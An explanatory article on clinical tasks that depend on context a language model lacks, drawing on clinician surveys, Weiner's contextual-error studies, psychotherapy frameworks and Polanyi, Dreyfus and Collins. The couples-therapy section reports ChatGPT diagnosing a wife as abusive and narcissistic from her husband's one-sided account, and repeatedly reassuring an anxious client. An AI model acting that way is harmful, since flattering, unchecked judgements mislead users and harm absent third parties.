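# Clinical Tasks That Depend on Context an AI System Lacks, and Over-Reliance on AI in Those Tasks

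## What a language model receives and what a clinician knows

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to follow the text it already has. Doctors, nurses and psychotherapists use these models to write up consultations, summarise records, suggest diagnoses and draft treatment plans, and patients also ask the models questions directly. Many clinical decisions depend on information the model never receives, such as how a patient sat, what she has told her doctor over ten years, or what a word for sadness means in her family. The model's advice may then be wrong because it lacks a fact that the clinician has, and the clinician may follow the advice anyway.

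Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 278 mental health professionals for *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*. They found that 43.5% reported using AI daily for administrative or support tasks, a group that included treatment planning, and 33.1% reported using it daily for transcribing sessions, translating or chatting with clients. The respondents were volunteers recruited through posters, newsletters and social media, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions.

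### What reaches the model

A model's input for one answer consists of instructions, typed text, attached records, stored memory, and sound or images if the system accepts them. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's technical documentation, describes the text a model can refer to while answering as a "working memory", separate from the text it was trained on. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about depression, but it has no information about a particular patient with depression unless a person or a piece of software supplies it.

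How much a language model receives about a patient depends on how the information is supplied. A therapist who types a question into a chat window supplies only what she types. A patient in the United States can connect hospital records and data from a phone or watch to ChatGPT, which may also carry over memories from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the system has only what the connected apps share, and some scores that a wearable calculates do not transfer. Records can also be out of date, as when a medicine stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link to the electronic record system Epic, which organisations, but not clinicians with individual accounts, can switch on.

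Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, usually take in less than a person in the room would. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a tool built at Singapore General Hospital that transcribes speech, identifies speakers and languages, and uses a language model to rework the transcript into a clinical note. Hesitation and tone are lost unless the transcript marks them, and the audio doesn't capture silent actions. If a patient touches her side and says "it hurts here", the transcript doesn't show where. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, family doctors had to add physical examination findings by hand because they had not spoken them aloud in enough detail. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in late 2024, and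 14 reported that scribes left out implicit information such as pointing gestures.

These losses carry over to later models because the draft note becomes part of the record those models receive. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error and another in which the average platform omitted or garbled 26.3% of the key clinical elements.

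### Six kinds of missing context

Missing context is information that bears on a clinical decision but is not in the model's input. Researchers who study algorithmic decisions define it formally. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), a model estimates the probability of an outcome Y from features X, and "unobservables" are further features Z that influence Y but are not available to the model. The clinician may have Z as private information, but some missing context is not known to anyone. Information missing from the input does not always matter, because a model can infer a good deal from what it does receive, such as many diagnoses from a list of medicines.

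The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of missing context | Example |
|---|---|
| Recorded but not supplied | A discharge letter mentions a bad reaction to a drug, and nobody attaches the letter to the question. |
| Perceptible but unrecorded | A man says that stairs are no trouble and grips the desk to stand up. |
| Built up over a relationship | A woman who has asked her family doctor for nothing in eleven years asks for a home visit. |
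| Local and cultural meaning | A widow hears her husband's voice at night, which her family regards as an ordinary part of mourning. |
| Disclosed only to someone trusted | A teenager tells the school nurse, and no one else, that he has stopped taking his tablets. |
| Skill that its owner cannot fully state | A ward nurse calls a doctor because a patient "looks wrong", before any measurement has changed. |

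When the information a model lacks has been recorded, someone can easily supply it the same day by attaching the letter or connecting the hospital's records. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a physician who acts on preferences that a patient voiced but nobody wrote down. Access to the chart would not give the model those preferences.

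When something a person can see or hear has a fixed meaning, a camera or a spoken sentence is enough to convey it. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories. The scribe got 98% of 2,160 data points right with video and 81% with sound alone. Without video, omissions rose from 10 to 358, and accuracy on the medicine's strength and form, the kind of facts printed on a label, fell from 97% to 28%. A pause is harder to interpret because its meaning varies. In *The Illusion of Competence*, the psychologist Gavazzi (2026) describes a psychologist who takes in a client's words together with the three-second pause before them, a slight lean forward and a catch in the voice at the mention of his father. Gavazzi concludes that language models cannot read the room because they have no access to it. This is true of a model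 working from text, but less certain for one with a camera and a microphone. Even a system that registered the pause would still need to work out its meaning, which depends on what the psychologist and client have already said to each other about the father.

Relational history is what has passed between a clinician and a patient over time, including trust, ruptures and repairs. Much of it consists of words, which a language model can receive. The Singapore scribe accepts conversations of up to about 96,000 words, which is about eleven hours of talk at ordinary speaking speed, or perhaps a dozen therapy sessions. Limits like this can be raised. It is less clear whether a complete transcript of two years would capture what passed between the two people or only what they said.

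A language model can be given only some of the local and cultural context. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, points out that the same pattern of movement, recorded by a phone, may reflect different mental states depending on a person's employment, circumstances and cultural norms. Typing that the patient works nights would prevent one such misreading, but somebody has to realise that the model needs this information. Other context, such as what silence means in a particular family, is seldom written down.

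Letting an AI system listen to a visit gives it more input, but patients who don't trust it may disclose less. Seven of the 17 doctors whom Huang and colleagues interviewed reported that patients' disclosure became conditional when an AI scribe was present. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a report by a work group of American psychologists, also warns that patients may change what they disclose when software is listening. The same report notes that many people who use AI for their mental health tell nobody that they do, including their medical providers. A chatbot may therefore have information that the patient's therapist lacks.

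Clinicians rely partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill they cannot fully put into words and so cannot fully convey in a prompt. Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, list several abilities that training programmes often leave implicit, including noticing process, detecting incongruence and judging timing. Trainees acquire these abilities through practice and supervision. If an AI system can acquire them at all, it will be from examples rather than from a longer prompt.

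### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

A model usually produces an answer even when its input lacks the deciding fact. OpenAI says it is improving its models' ability to ask for missing context, which helps when the input indicates that something is missing. If nothing in the input indicates this, the model is unlikely to ask, and the outcome then depends on how much weight the clinician gives the answer.

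Over-reliance is giving AI advice more weight than its accuracy and the person's own information justify, and under-reliance is giving it less. Older accounts focus on accuracy. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* recounts how Parasuraman and Riley, writing on automation in general, used "misuse" for over-reliance that leads people to miss a system's errors, and how Lee and See later argued that trust should match a system's demonstrated capabilities. The person's own information also matters because a system that deserves a lot of trust on average can deserve very little for a patient about whom the clinician has decisive information.

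Some experiments use a simpler measure. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. This definition is easy to score, but it wrongly includes a doctor who follows bad advice with no way of knowing better, and it misses one who sets aside strong evidence of her own to follow advice that happens to be correct.

The same people can rely on an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own judgement with an algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. One likely reason is that, in many settings, decision-makers don't clearly understand which information the algorithm has and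 which it lacks (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*).

Automation bias is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The review also raises the concern that fluent, assured text strengthens this tendency, though the studies it found had not tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because no system prompted her. Clinicians can also over-rely on AI without this bias. A conscientious therapist can check every line of an AI summary against her notes,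 find it all supported, and still give it too much weight, given that the model had only those notes.

### A constructed case: the agreeable patient

Marta, an invented patient, is 34 and has seen the same therapist every week for fourteen months for depression. She argues about the homework, comes late, and once called one of the therapist's remarks stupid. Then the therapist goes away for three weeks at two days' notice. When they meet again, Marta is on time, says she hopes the therapist got some rest, agrees with each suggestion, and hands over every worksheet. Three sessions go like this, and her score on a depression questionnaire falls from 14 to 9.

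The therapist's notes on these three sessions are short and accurate. They record that the patient was punctual, completed the homework, agreed with the plan and raised no concerns, and they include the questionnaire score. She pastes them into a language model and asks how treatment is going. The answer describes good engagement, falling symptoms and a strong therapeutic alliance, and suggests meeting fortnightly as a step towards ending treatment. Therapeutic alliance means the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment.

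The answer is reasonable given those notes, but work by Cross and colleagues offers grounds for a different one. They write that ruptures in a therapy relationship are often subtle before they are obvious, and that a client who feels let down may become more polite, more compliant and less spontaneous. If that has happened here, Marta's politeness is a form of withdrawal, and a proposal to meet less often will confirm whatever she concluded during the three weeks. In the division of work they propose, a model might detect disagreement, disengagement or negative sentiment, but Marta's notes contain none of these. The framework is based on theory and their clinical experience and has not been tested in a trial, so withdrawal is only a plausible reading.

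The easiest correction is to give the model information already in Marta's file. Her intake assessment records that her mother spent a winter in hospital when Marta was nine, and that Marta became "no trouble to anyone". Given that assessment and one typed line about the therapist's absence, a current model might well raise withdrawal as a possibility. Video would also show that she kept her coat on and answered "fine" before the question was over, though she may have kept the coat on because the room was cold.

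Relational history matters more. In the fifth month, after a cancelled session, Marta was courteous for two weeks and then nearly left therapy. The therapist remembers this vividly, but her note from the time reads "brief dip, resolved". Marta's courtesy may also have a cultural explanation and be a sign of neither progress nor withdrawal. She had heard from the receptionist that the therapist had gone to a funeral, and in her family nobody reproaches the bereaved.

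Marta has also told her sister that she is thinking of stopping, but neither the model nor the therapist has this information. She might tell the therapist if asked, though perhaps not while a recorder is running. The therapist's work also takes skill. In the second session back, the therapist has a sense of being managed, can't say what causes it, and must decide whether to bring up the absence now or wait a week.

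This context changes how the answer should be read, but it doesn't prove the therapist right. She may feel guilty about her leave and mistake Marta's relief for hurt, and the five-point drop deserves some weight. If Marta is better and the therapist dismisses the answer because it came from a machine, that is under-reliance. Cutting the sessions because of the answer, despite what she remembers of the fifth month, would be over-reliance, and it would be an error of commission if the answer proved wrong.

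### Three views, and where they part

On one view, no amount of added information would make a model an adequate judge of Marta, because she can only be understood within a relationship. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy argues that a model given a transcript of everything the patient ever said would still have no stake in how her life goes.

Others think engineering and training can narrow the gap, as hospitals connect records, developers add cameras, and systems learn the skill from examples the way trainees do. Cross and colleagues expect therapists to keep the relational work for now, but they concede that it is no longer enough to call therapy "too human" to replace.

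A third position is that clinicians may have information the model lacks but use it badly, or have less of it than they think. *Discretion in the Loop* treats this as an empirical question and examines whether and how advisers in a real advising service use information the algorithm lacks.

The disagreement is about whether a system can acquire, from records, sensors or examples, what an experienced clinician perceives, and whether treatment requires a human clinician regardless of what information the system has. It is also about whether clinicians make better decisions when they depart from AI advice because of something only they know, and whether they can tell beforehand when doing so will help.

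## Which clinical tasks depend on missing context, and how much

A model can explain what an antidepressant does without knowing anything about Marta, but it can hardly judge from three short notes whether her therapist should raise the three-week absence today or wait. The second task depends more on missing context. A task's dependence on missing context is the share of the information deciding the right answer that the model neither has in its input nor can infer from it. We can gauge this dependence by imagining two patients about whom the model receives the same input and asking how often the right answer would differ between them.

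The table ranks nine tasks roughly by how much they depend on context that a text-based model lacks. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and a task's place in it can change with the information people give the model.

| Task | What the model often lacks | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient education and scheduling | The patient's worries, reading level and working hours | Low |
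| Note-taking | Whatever nobody said aloud | Low to moderate |
| Guideline look-up | Facts that decide whether the guideline fits this patient | Low for finding the rule, higher for applying it |
| Differential diagnosis: ranking the conditions that could explain the symptoms | Examination findings, home circumstances, symptoms the patient has not mentioned | Moderate |
| Case formulation: a working account of why this patient has these problems and what should help | What events meant to the patient, and how the problems show up with the therapist | Moderate to high |
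| Suicide-risk assessment | What the patient conceals, what relatives have noticed, what means are at hand | High |
| Pacing of exposure therapy | Whether the feared situation is safe, and how much distress the patient can bear today | High |
| Challenging a patient's belief or habit | Whether the belief is accurate, and whether the relationship can stand disagreement | High |
| Rupture and repair | What the therapist did, and how this patient shows hurt | Very high |

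### Tasks that need little beyond the input

Family doctors already use language models for some of their easier work. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors described using them to answer patients' messages and to turn medical jargon into plain language. One Dutch doctor asked a tool called Aletta how to reply to an electronic consultation, then reworded the answer for the patient before sending it, which gave the doctor a chance to add context the tool lacked.

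Daniel Barron, a clinician writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, would let AI book follow-ups and give standard information on sleep hygiene, but would keep substantial human oversight of definitive diagnoses. He sorts tasks largely by risk, which only partly matches how much they depend on missing context. For example, misreading a mammogram is high-risk even though the image contains most of the information needed to read it, while choosing an appointment time carries little risk but may depend entirely on when a patient's son can drive her.

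Visit notes can differ from what happened, whoever writes them, even though everything relevant seems to be in the room. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, sent actors posing as patients on 217 visits to primary care practices in New Jersey and compared secret recordings with the clinicians' notes. Before the clinicians received any feedback, for 18% of the items checked, the notes recorded tasks that nobody had performed. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* reports that clinicians often do not assess how well a patient manages daily activities, and when they do, they often fail to write it down. Even a model that receives the whole chart will therefore get some false entries and lack some relevant facts.

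Guideline look-up tests models on nearly complete input. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested a model with either the relevant excerpt of a guideline or the full document. With the full document, the error rates were 1.49% for omitting a first-line treatment or main test, 1.99% for misapplying a cutoff or subgroup rule, and 2.55% for leaving out a secondary check. With the excerpt alone, each rate was about 1% or lower. One error involved a woman whose blood counts were still falling three days after a caesarean. The guideline stated that such a course rules out an uncomplicated form of HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, and points to acute leukaemia. The model had all the necessary context but failed to use it, giving only obstetric and clotting diagnoses and omitting leukaemia.

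Real records are messier than written cases. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) found that a model with access to patients' own records sometimes made recommendations without accounting for missing recent laboratory results or a missing allergy history. Less often, it gave care or diet advice that ignored documented homelessness, food insecurity or lack of money. Giving a model the patient's record makes a task less dependent on missing context, but someone still has to check whether the model used the information in it.

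### Contextual errors in ordinary medical visits

Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, has spent years studying medical visits in which the right plan depends on a fact about the patient's life. He and his colleagues call it a contextual error when a clinician could have addressed such a fact but didn't, and the plan is inappropriate as a result. *Integrating Contextual Factors into Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Contextual Error* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps for avoiding these errors: the clinician notices a clue, asks about it, recognises that the answer bears on the problem, and changes the plan. In the paper's example, Mr Jones's diabetes has worsened. When asked why, he says that he now works nights and eats at different times, so he needs a new insulin schedule.

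For their best-known study, published in 2010, Weiner's team trained actors to pose as patients. The actors made 399 unannounced visits to 111 specialists in internal medicine around Chicago and Milwaukee between April 2007 and April 2009, American Medical News (2010) reported. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. Weiner described how the scripts worked in an interview for UIC's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*. A man with worsening asthma says that things have been tough since he lost his job. In the baseline version, a doctor who follows this up learns that he is on his wife's insurance, and the right plan is more asthma medication. In the contextual version, he can't afford his expensive inhaler and is using it every other day, so prescribing more of it is useless and he needs a cheaper equivalent.

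The two men initially give the same complaint and the same remark about the job, but they need opposite plans. A model given only that information could not distinguish the two cases, though it could request more.

The doctors managed 73% of the baseline cases without error. They managed 38% when the script added a medical complication, 22% when it added a contextual one, and 9% when it added both. Longer visits did not produce better results. The team built an opportunity for error into every script, so these figures measure how doctors respond to a standard test, not how often contextual errors occur in practice.

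Some doctors asked about the patient's circumstances, learned the deciding fact and still did not act on it. In the asthma case, Weiner and colleagues report that doctors followed up the hint on 80% of visits, but only 30% of visits ended with a plan that fitted the man's circumstances. Another actor, playing a man of 73 with unexplained weight loss, gave 50 doctors four clues that he was homeless and short of food. Doctors who recognised the cause referred him to social services and meal deliveries. Those who missed it typically tested for cancer with a CT scan, a colonoscopy and a chest X-ray. Those tests are a sensible response to unexplained weight loss, and a model given only his age and symptom would probably suggest them too.

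The cases were not medically obscure. Before sending the actors out, the team revised each case until board-certified doctors who read it on paper, with the life circumstance spelled out, seldom made an error. Across about 400 visits, contextual errors added $231 per visit in unnecessary or misdirected care, against $30 for biomedical errors. (Weiner and colleagues call the $231 a mean, while Schwartz and colleagues call it a median.)

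To find out how common such errors are with real patients, the researchers asked 601 people to carry concealed recorders into their appointments. Clues appeared in 67% of the visits, and a relevant life circumstance came to light in 35%. Doctors addressed that circumstance 59% of the time, so about 14% of all visits contained a contextual error.

In a later and much larger study at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) analysed 4,496 recordings of visits to 666 clinicians. The clinicians asked about 55% of the clues. Before receiving feedback they addressed 67% of the circumstances that emerged, and afterwards 72%. One patient's diabetes had worsened because thieves had twice taken his medicines from the entrance to his building. His clinician asked why his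 blood sugar had risen and had the medicines sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and four months later it had improved. The original problem improved in 73% of cases where the plan took account of the circumstance and 46% where it did not. The plans were not randomly assigned, so some of that gap may reflect which problems were easier to solve.

*Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in which patients answered seven questions about difficulties with their care before the visit. For one group, software added the answers to the clinician's note, along with missed appointments and similar signs from the record. Over 452 visits, clinicians who saw this information asked about 59% of the clues, compared with 50% in the control group. Even with the context on screen, they took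 account of only 58% of the circumstances in their care plans, again compared with 50%. Patients' problems were no more likely to improve.

Clinicians, then, often miss context they could have learned by asking, and sometimes don't use context they have. This weakens the simple contrast between a model that lacks the facts and a doctor who knows them. People can also describe much of the context in these studies, such as a lost job, failing eyesight or a drug's price. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, a study of specialist care, clinicians recalled 25 cases in which they had adapted treatment to a patient's circumstances. Speech supplied a clue in 72% of these cases, medical facts in 44% and non-verbal signs in 12%. Clinicians may be more likely to remember clues that are easy to describe, but a model given audio of the visit would have received many of the clues they reported.

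A model that reads only the chart afterwards has less to work with, because contextual errors rarely show in the record, as Weiner and colleagues explain. A doctor who raises the dose of an insulin without learning that the patient can't afford it will write only that the diabetes was poorly controlled and that she increased the dose. The note is coherent and the treatment looks reasonable, so a model has no sign that anything is missing. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* also uses the term "contextual errors" for AI outputs that appear plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation.

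### How therapists learn when a rule applies

Psychotherapists often have to judge what a fact means for a particular patient at a particular moment, and they draw on earlier sessions to do so. The psychologist James Bennett-Levy's declarative-procedural-reflective model, published in 2006, describes how therapists acquire this skill.

The declarative system holds what a therapist learns from teaching and reading, and the procedural system turns that knowledge into action with a patient. *Self-reflection as the metacognitive “rubber band” for psychologists in practice* illustrates the difference with graded exposure, in which a patient faces a feared situation in steps of increasing difficulty. Knowing the steps is declarative, while knowing how and when to take each one is procedural. When something doesn't fit, the therapist uses the reflective system to attend to the problem, reconstruct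 what happened and work out what it implies. *Reflective writing* explains that the results then return to the other two systems as a plan to act, to change something or to leave things as they are.

Over time this produces increasingly refined "when-then" rules. According to *The effect of self-reflection on the outcomes of online clinical skills training*, the process often starts when the actual outcome differs from the expected one. Marta's therapist might start with this rule: when a patient does the homework and agrees with the plan, then move on to harder work. In the fifth month, Marta was courteous just before she nearly left, and the therapist now has a second rule: when Marta turns agreeable after a disappointment, then discuss the disappointment first. A model may have learned the first rule in training, but the second depends on an episode that the notes record only as "brief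 dip, resolved".

Cross and colleagues use Bennett-Levy's model to ask which tasks therapists might share with language models. They expect AI to support declarative work and some procedural work, and they expect reflective judgement to stay mostly with therapists. Their relational-adaptive-accountability framework sorts eight functions into three domains:

- **Relational:** challenging the patient, using the therapeutic relationship itself as a means of change, noticing and repairing ruptures, and bearing witness to suffering.
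- **Adaptive:** adjusting pace, emotional arousal and challenge from moment to moment, and changing the treatment when it demands more than the patient can manage.
- **Accountability:** taking responsibility for clinical judgements under uncertainty, and for care beyond the session, including work with other professionals and discharge.

An accompanying table divides the work at twelve points in therapy. Six of them, in shortened form, are these:

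| Point in therapy | What a model might do | What the therapist would do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Collect and organise symptoms, history and goals; identify questions nobody has asked | Decide what matters and when the patient's account is unreliable |
| Case formulation | Draft possible explanations from established psychological models | Develop the explanation with the patient and revise it as the relationship reveals more |
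| Avoidance | Identify disengagement and, if prompted, suggest other tasks | Distinguish fear from realistic danger and judge whether to push |
| Pace | Adjust difficulty using reported symptoms and engagement data | Judge from words, manner and circumstances what the patient can manage now |
| Practice between sessions | Send reminders, review progress and identify missed tasks | Work out why the patient missed them |
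| Review | Summarise the evidence and list options for referral | Decide whether to continue, adapt or escalate, and discuss it with the patient |

In most rows, the model handles what someone has reported, and the therapist decides what the report means. A patient may skip a worksheet because she was busy, ashamed, overwhelmed or angry with her therapist, and the skipped worksheet looks the same in each case.

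Missing context is only one basis for the framework's ranking of tasks. Cross and colleagues keep the accountability functions with humans because somebody must bear responsibility for the consequences, even if a model had every relevant fact. They also place the functions on what they call a provisional continuum, from those more open to support by a model to those that currently depend more on a therapist. They derived the framework without a systematic review, formal consensus process or empirical study, and offer it as a source of hypotheses rather than a validated scale. To test it, they suggest giving the same multi-turn clinical scenarios to models, to therapists and to therapists using models, and having experts rate the responses blind. They also acknowledge that not every therapist shows these skills consistently and that some clients may not need them.

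### Exposure therapy on a dangerous street

Exposure therapy is based on the premise that the feared outcome is unlikely. The patient stays in the situation, the outcome doesn't happen, and the fear weakens. Cross and colleagues point out that the premise can be false for a person with post-traumatic stress disorder who lives in a high-crime neighbourhood.

Suppose a man was robbed near his home one night and no longer goes out after dark. His therapist gives a model the diagnosis, the robbery and the avoidance, and asks for an exposure plan. A textbook plan would have him stand at his front door at dusk, then walk to the corner with a friend, and finally walk there alone at ten at night. If the street is quiet and the robbery was a rare event, this may be a good plan. If two neighbours have been robbed on that corner since, the last step could get him hurt, and a second robbery would teach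 him that he was right to stay in. The therapist might instead choose a safer place for the evening walks, or work on his memory of the robbery without sending him to the corner.

One typed sentence about the street would correct the plan. But as in Weiner's studies, the human may not know the fact either, since a therapist who drives in from another part of town would have to think to ask about it.

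The context needed to pace the sessions is harder to supply in a sentence. The therapist has to notice avoidance that the patient hides, perhaps even from himself, and distinguish useful distress from overwhelming distress. Cross and colleagues add that people often tolerate this work because they trust the therapist to stay with them. A distress rating from one to ten, typed into an app, gives a model part of this information, but it doesn't show whether a patient who reports a four is coping or has gone numb.

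Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, describe a similar ambiguity in a treatment for people with borderline personality disorder, which often involves intense emotions and self-harm. Calling for support during a strong urge to self-harm is skilful if the patient can't yet bear the emotion alone, but it maintains the problem if she is now calling to be reassured yet again that nothing bad will happen. The difference depends on how often she calls, what she can already manage and what she is working towards. A log of earlier calls would at least show how often she calls. The 17 Swedish psychologists interviewed for the study were more doubtful that an AI system could identify when validation helps than that it could produce validating words. Their doubts are expectations about a future system, since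 they had not tested one.

Suicide-risk assessment involves the same problem with much less room for error. A patient may call after getting a poor exam grade and say that she wants to hurt herself. Liljedahl and colleagues outline a response in which the therapist validates her distress, coaches her through a plan for the evening and, if the risk warrants it, helps her put the means of self-harm out of reach. Judging that risk may require knowing what she has at home, whether this call resembles earlier ones, and whether she tends to say less than she means. She may withhold some of this from everyone. A model can still help. Robert Levenson, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, imagines systems that review therapy recordings for patterns suggesting a raised risk of suicide. Such a system might catch a remark that a tired therapist missed.

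### A couple's quarrel, from one side

Daniel Katz, a clinical psychologist in Massachusetts, described a couples therapy case in *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in January 2026. The couple were in their late thirties, and their relationship was full of conflict. One day the husband hurried in with a printout. He had given ChatGPT his version of an argument, and it had called his wife's communication "highly problematic" and "abusive" and suggested that she had traits of narcissistic personality disorder.

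ChatGPT had no information about the husband's history of trauma. Katz describes him as hypersensitive and always on the lookout for threats, and over many sessions had watched his jaw clench and his shoulders tighten at the first sign of criticism. Given that history, a remark he experienced as an attack might have been an ordinary complaint. ChatGPT also lacked the wife's account and, according to Katz, did not press for more context before reaching its conclusions.

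The husband could easily have supplied some of this context by typing a line about his past. But he would first have had to suspect that his past was colouring his account, and he was its only source. However much detail he added, ChatGPT would still have lacked his wife's side. A cautious model could have prompted him for it, or refused to diagnose someone described only by her husband during a quarrel.

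The case is one therapist's recollection and doesn't include the transcript or the version of ChatGPT. It also can't show how often such things happen. Private information doesn't always lead to the right reading, either. Some partners are abusive, and a therapist who knew of a man's trauma could mistake a justified complaint for sensitivity. Katz's advantage was that he could hear both people, watch them together and revise his view at the next session.

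Another of Katz's clients kept asking ChatGPT whether he had been wrong to leave his ex-partner, and each time it told him that the decision had been sound. One such answer might be harmless, and even correct, but the repetition was a problem because the relief soon faded and he asked again. In therapy, Katz names the pattern and helps him stay with the discomfort. Stored memory could let a model detect the same pattern, but that wouldn't be enough if the model still tended to reassure. Cross and colleagues attribute that tendency to developers optimising models for helpfulness and engagement, which is a separate problem from missing information. They also argue that challenging a patient works only when patient and therapist have enough trust and agree on what the treatment is for. A therapist who has just returned from an unexplained absence may have less of that trust than a reader of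 her notes would expect.

### Rupture and repair

In a rupture, some of the missing context is about the therapist. Cross and colleagues expect a skilled therapist to notice the change in the patient, consider how she contributed to the rupture, and decide whether to name what has happened, explore it or slow down. Marta's therapist would have to ask herself whether she announced her leave too abruptly and whether guilt is distorting her judgement. She is unlikely to type these doubts into a model, and she may not have admitted them to herself.

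Other information doesn't exist until the therapist acts. If she tells Marta that a three-week break at two days' notice must have been hard, Marta may shrug, cry, change the subject or say that she was glad of the break. Her answer shows the therapist whether there was a rupture, and the exchange lets Marta find out whether she can be angry without the therapist withdrawing. A model can suggest the opening sentence, but its input can't include Marta's reply until someone has spoken to her, and what she is willing to say will depend partly on who asks.

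## The case that tacit and relational skills cannot be replicated

Marta's therapist has to decide whether to bring up her absence today or wait a week, and she can't say what makes her feel managed. The ward nurse who calls a doctor because a patient "looks wrong" is in a similar position. Some philosophers and many clinicians believe that no AI system could replicate such skills. The philosophical case comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, Hubert Dreyfus and Harry Collins. Clinicians have added arguments about empathy and what a therapist has at stake.

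### Polanyi on clues we cannot list

Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*). *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains that when we recognise something as a whole, we rely on many details without attending to them. We read a mood in a face but can name its signs only vaguely, and any description we give of a friend would fit millions of strangers. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, then recognised the man in a film of him walking.

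Polanyi counts medical diagnosis among these skills. A student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until she has learned to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance. Even with a teacher, Polanyi thinks, she has to get from the instructions to the performance by her own effort, and if she succeeds, she has discovered something the teacher couldn't tell her.

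On this account, the nurse relies on the patient's colour, his breathing and perhaps the way he holds his cup, while attending to the man himself. If the doctor asks what is wrong, she may name one or two of these details, but many other patients on the ward will show them too. The therapist's timing works similarly. Polanyi adds that attending to the details can ruin the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball. A therapist who monitors the length of her own pauses may stop listening to Marta. If she typed every clue she could name into a language model, she would still leave out how the clues fit together.

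### Dreyfus on experts who no longer follow rules

Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, began criticising artificial intelligence research in the 1960s, while teaching at MIT. He and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill, from novice to expert, which he explained in an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*. A learner driver who changes gear at exactly ten miles an hour will stall on a hill, so he adopts a looser rule and changes when the engine sounds strained, while an expert driver changes gear without consulting a rule.

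This differs from Bennett-Levy's model, in which therapists keep refining their "when-then" rules. A trainee might follow a rule to name every rupture promptly. If Marta's therapist is an expert in Dreyfus's sense, she responds to Marta without having a longer and better rule about absences and funerals. Any rule she offered afterwards would be a reconstruction.

Dreyfus also thought that people become experts only by caring how things turn out. A driver finds out quickly whether he has done well, but someone learning to deal with other people often has no such test and depends on feeling regret or satisfaction. His evidence came from nursing, where Patricia Benner had applied the five stages. For *Expertise in Nursing Practice*, Benner, Tanner and Chesla studied 130 hospital nurses, most of them in critical care, over six years and observed 48 of them at work. They concluded that knowing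 how close or distant to be with patients and families seems central to becoming an expert. According to Dreyfus, nurses who let themselves feel bad about a death that went badly may become experts, while those who find their failures too painful keep their distance, stay merely competent and burn out. If he is right, the ward nurse's worry comes partly from earlier patients whose decline still troubles her, and a language model has no such history.

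### Collins on knowledge that belongs to a group

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. He uses "relational" to refer to what people have or haven't told each other, not to the bond between a clinician and a patient. The clinical examples below are invented.

| Kind | Why it is tacit | The therapist's timing | The nurse's worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone is keeping it secret, or nobody realised that another person needed it | Marta turned polite in the fifth month and then nearly left, which the notes don't say | This man usually jokes during the drug round, and tonight he didn't |
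| Somatic | The body can do it, but its owner can't describe how | Letting a silence run without stiffening | Sensing a change in his breathing while straightening a pillow |
| Collective | It belongs to a society or group, and people absorb it by living there | Whether Marta's family would think it decent to complain to someone just back from a funeral | How ill a patient must look on this ward to justify waking a doctor |

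*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of his book, explains that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable. The nurse's threshold for waking a doctor is the same sort of judgement.

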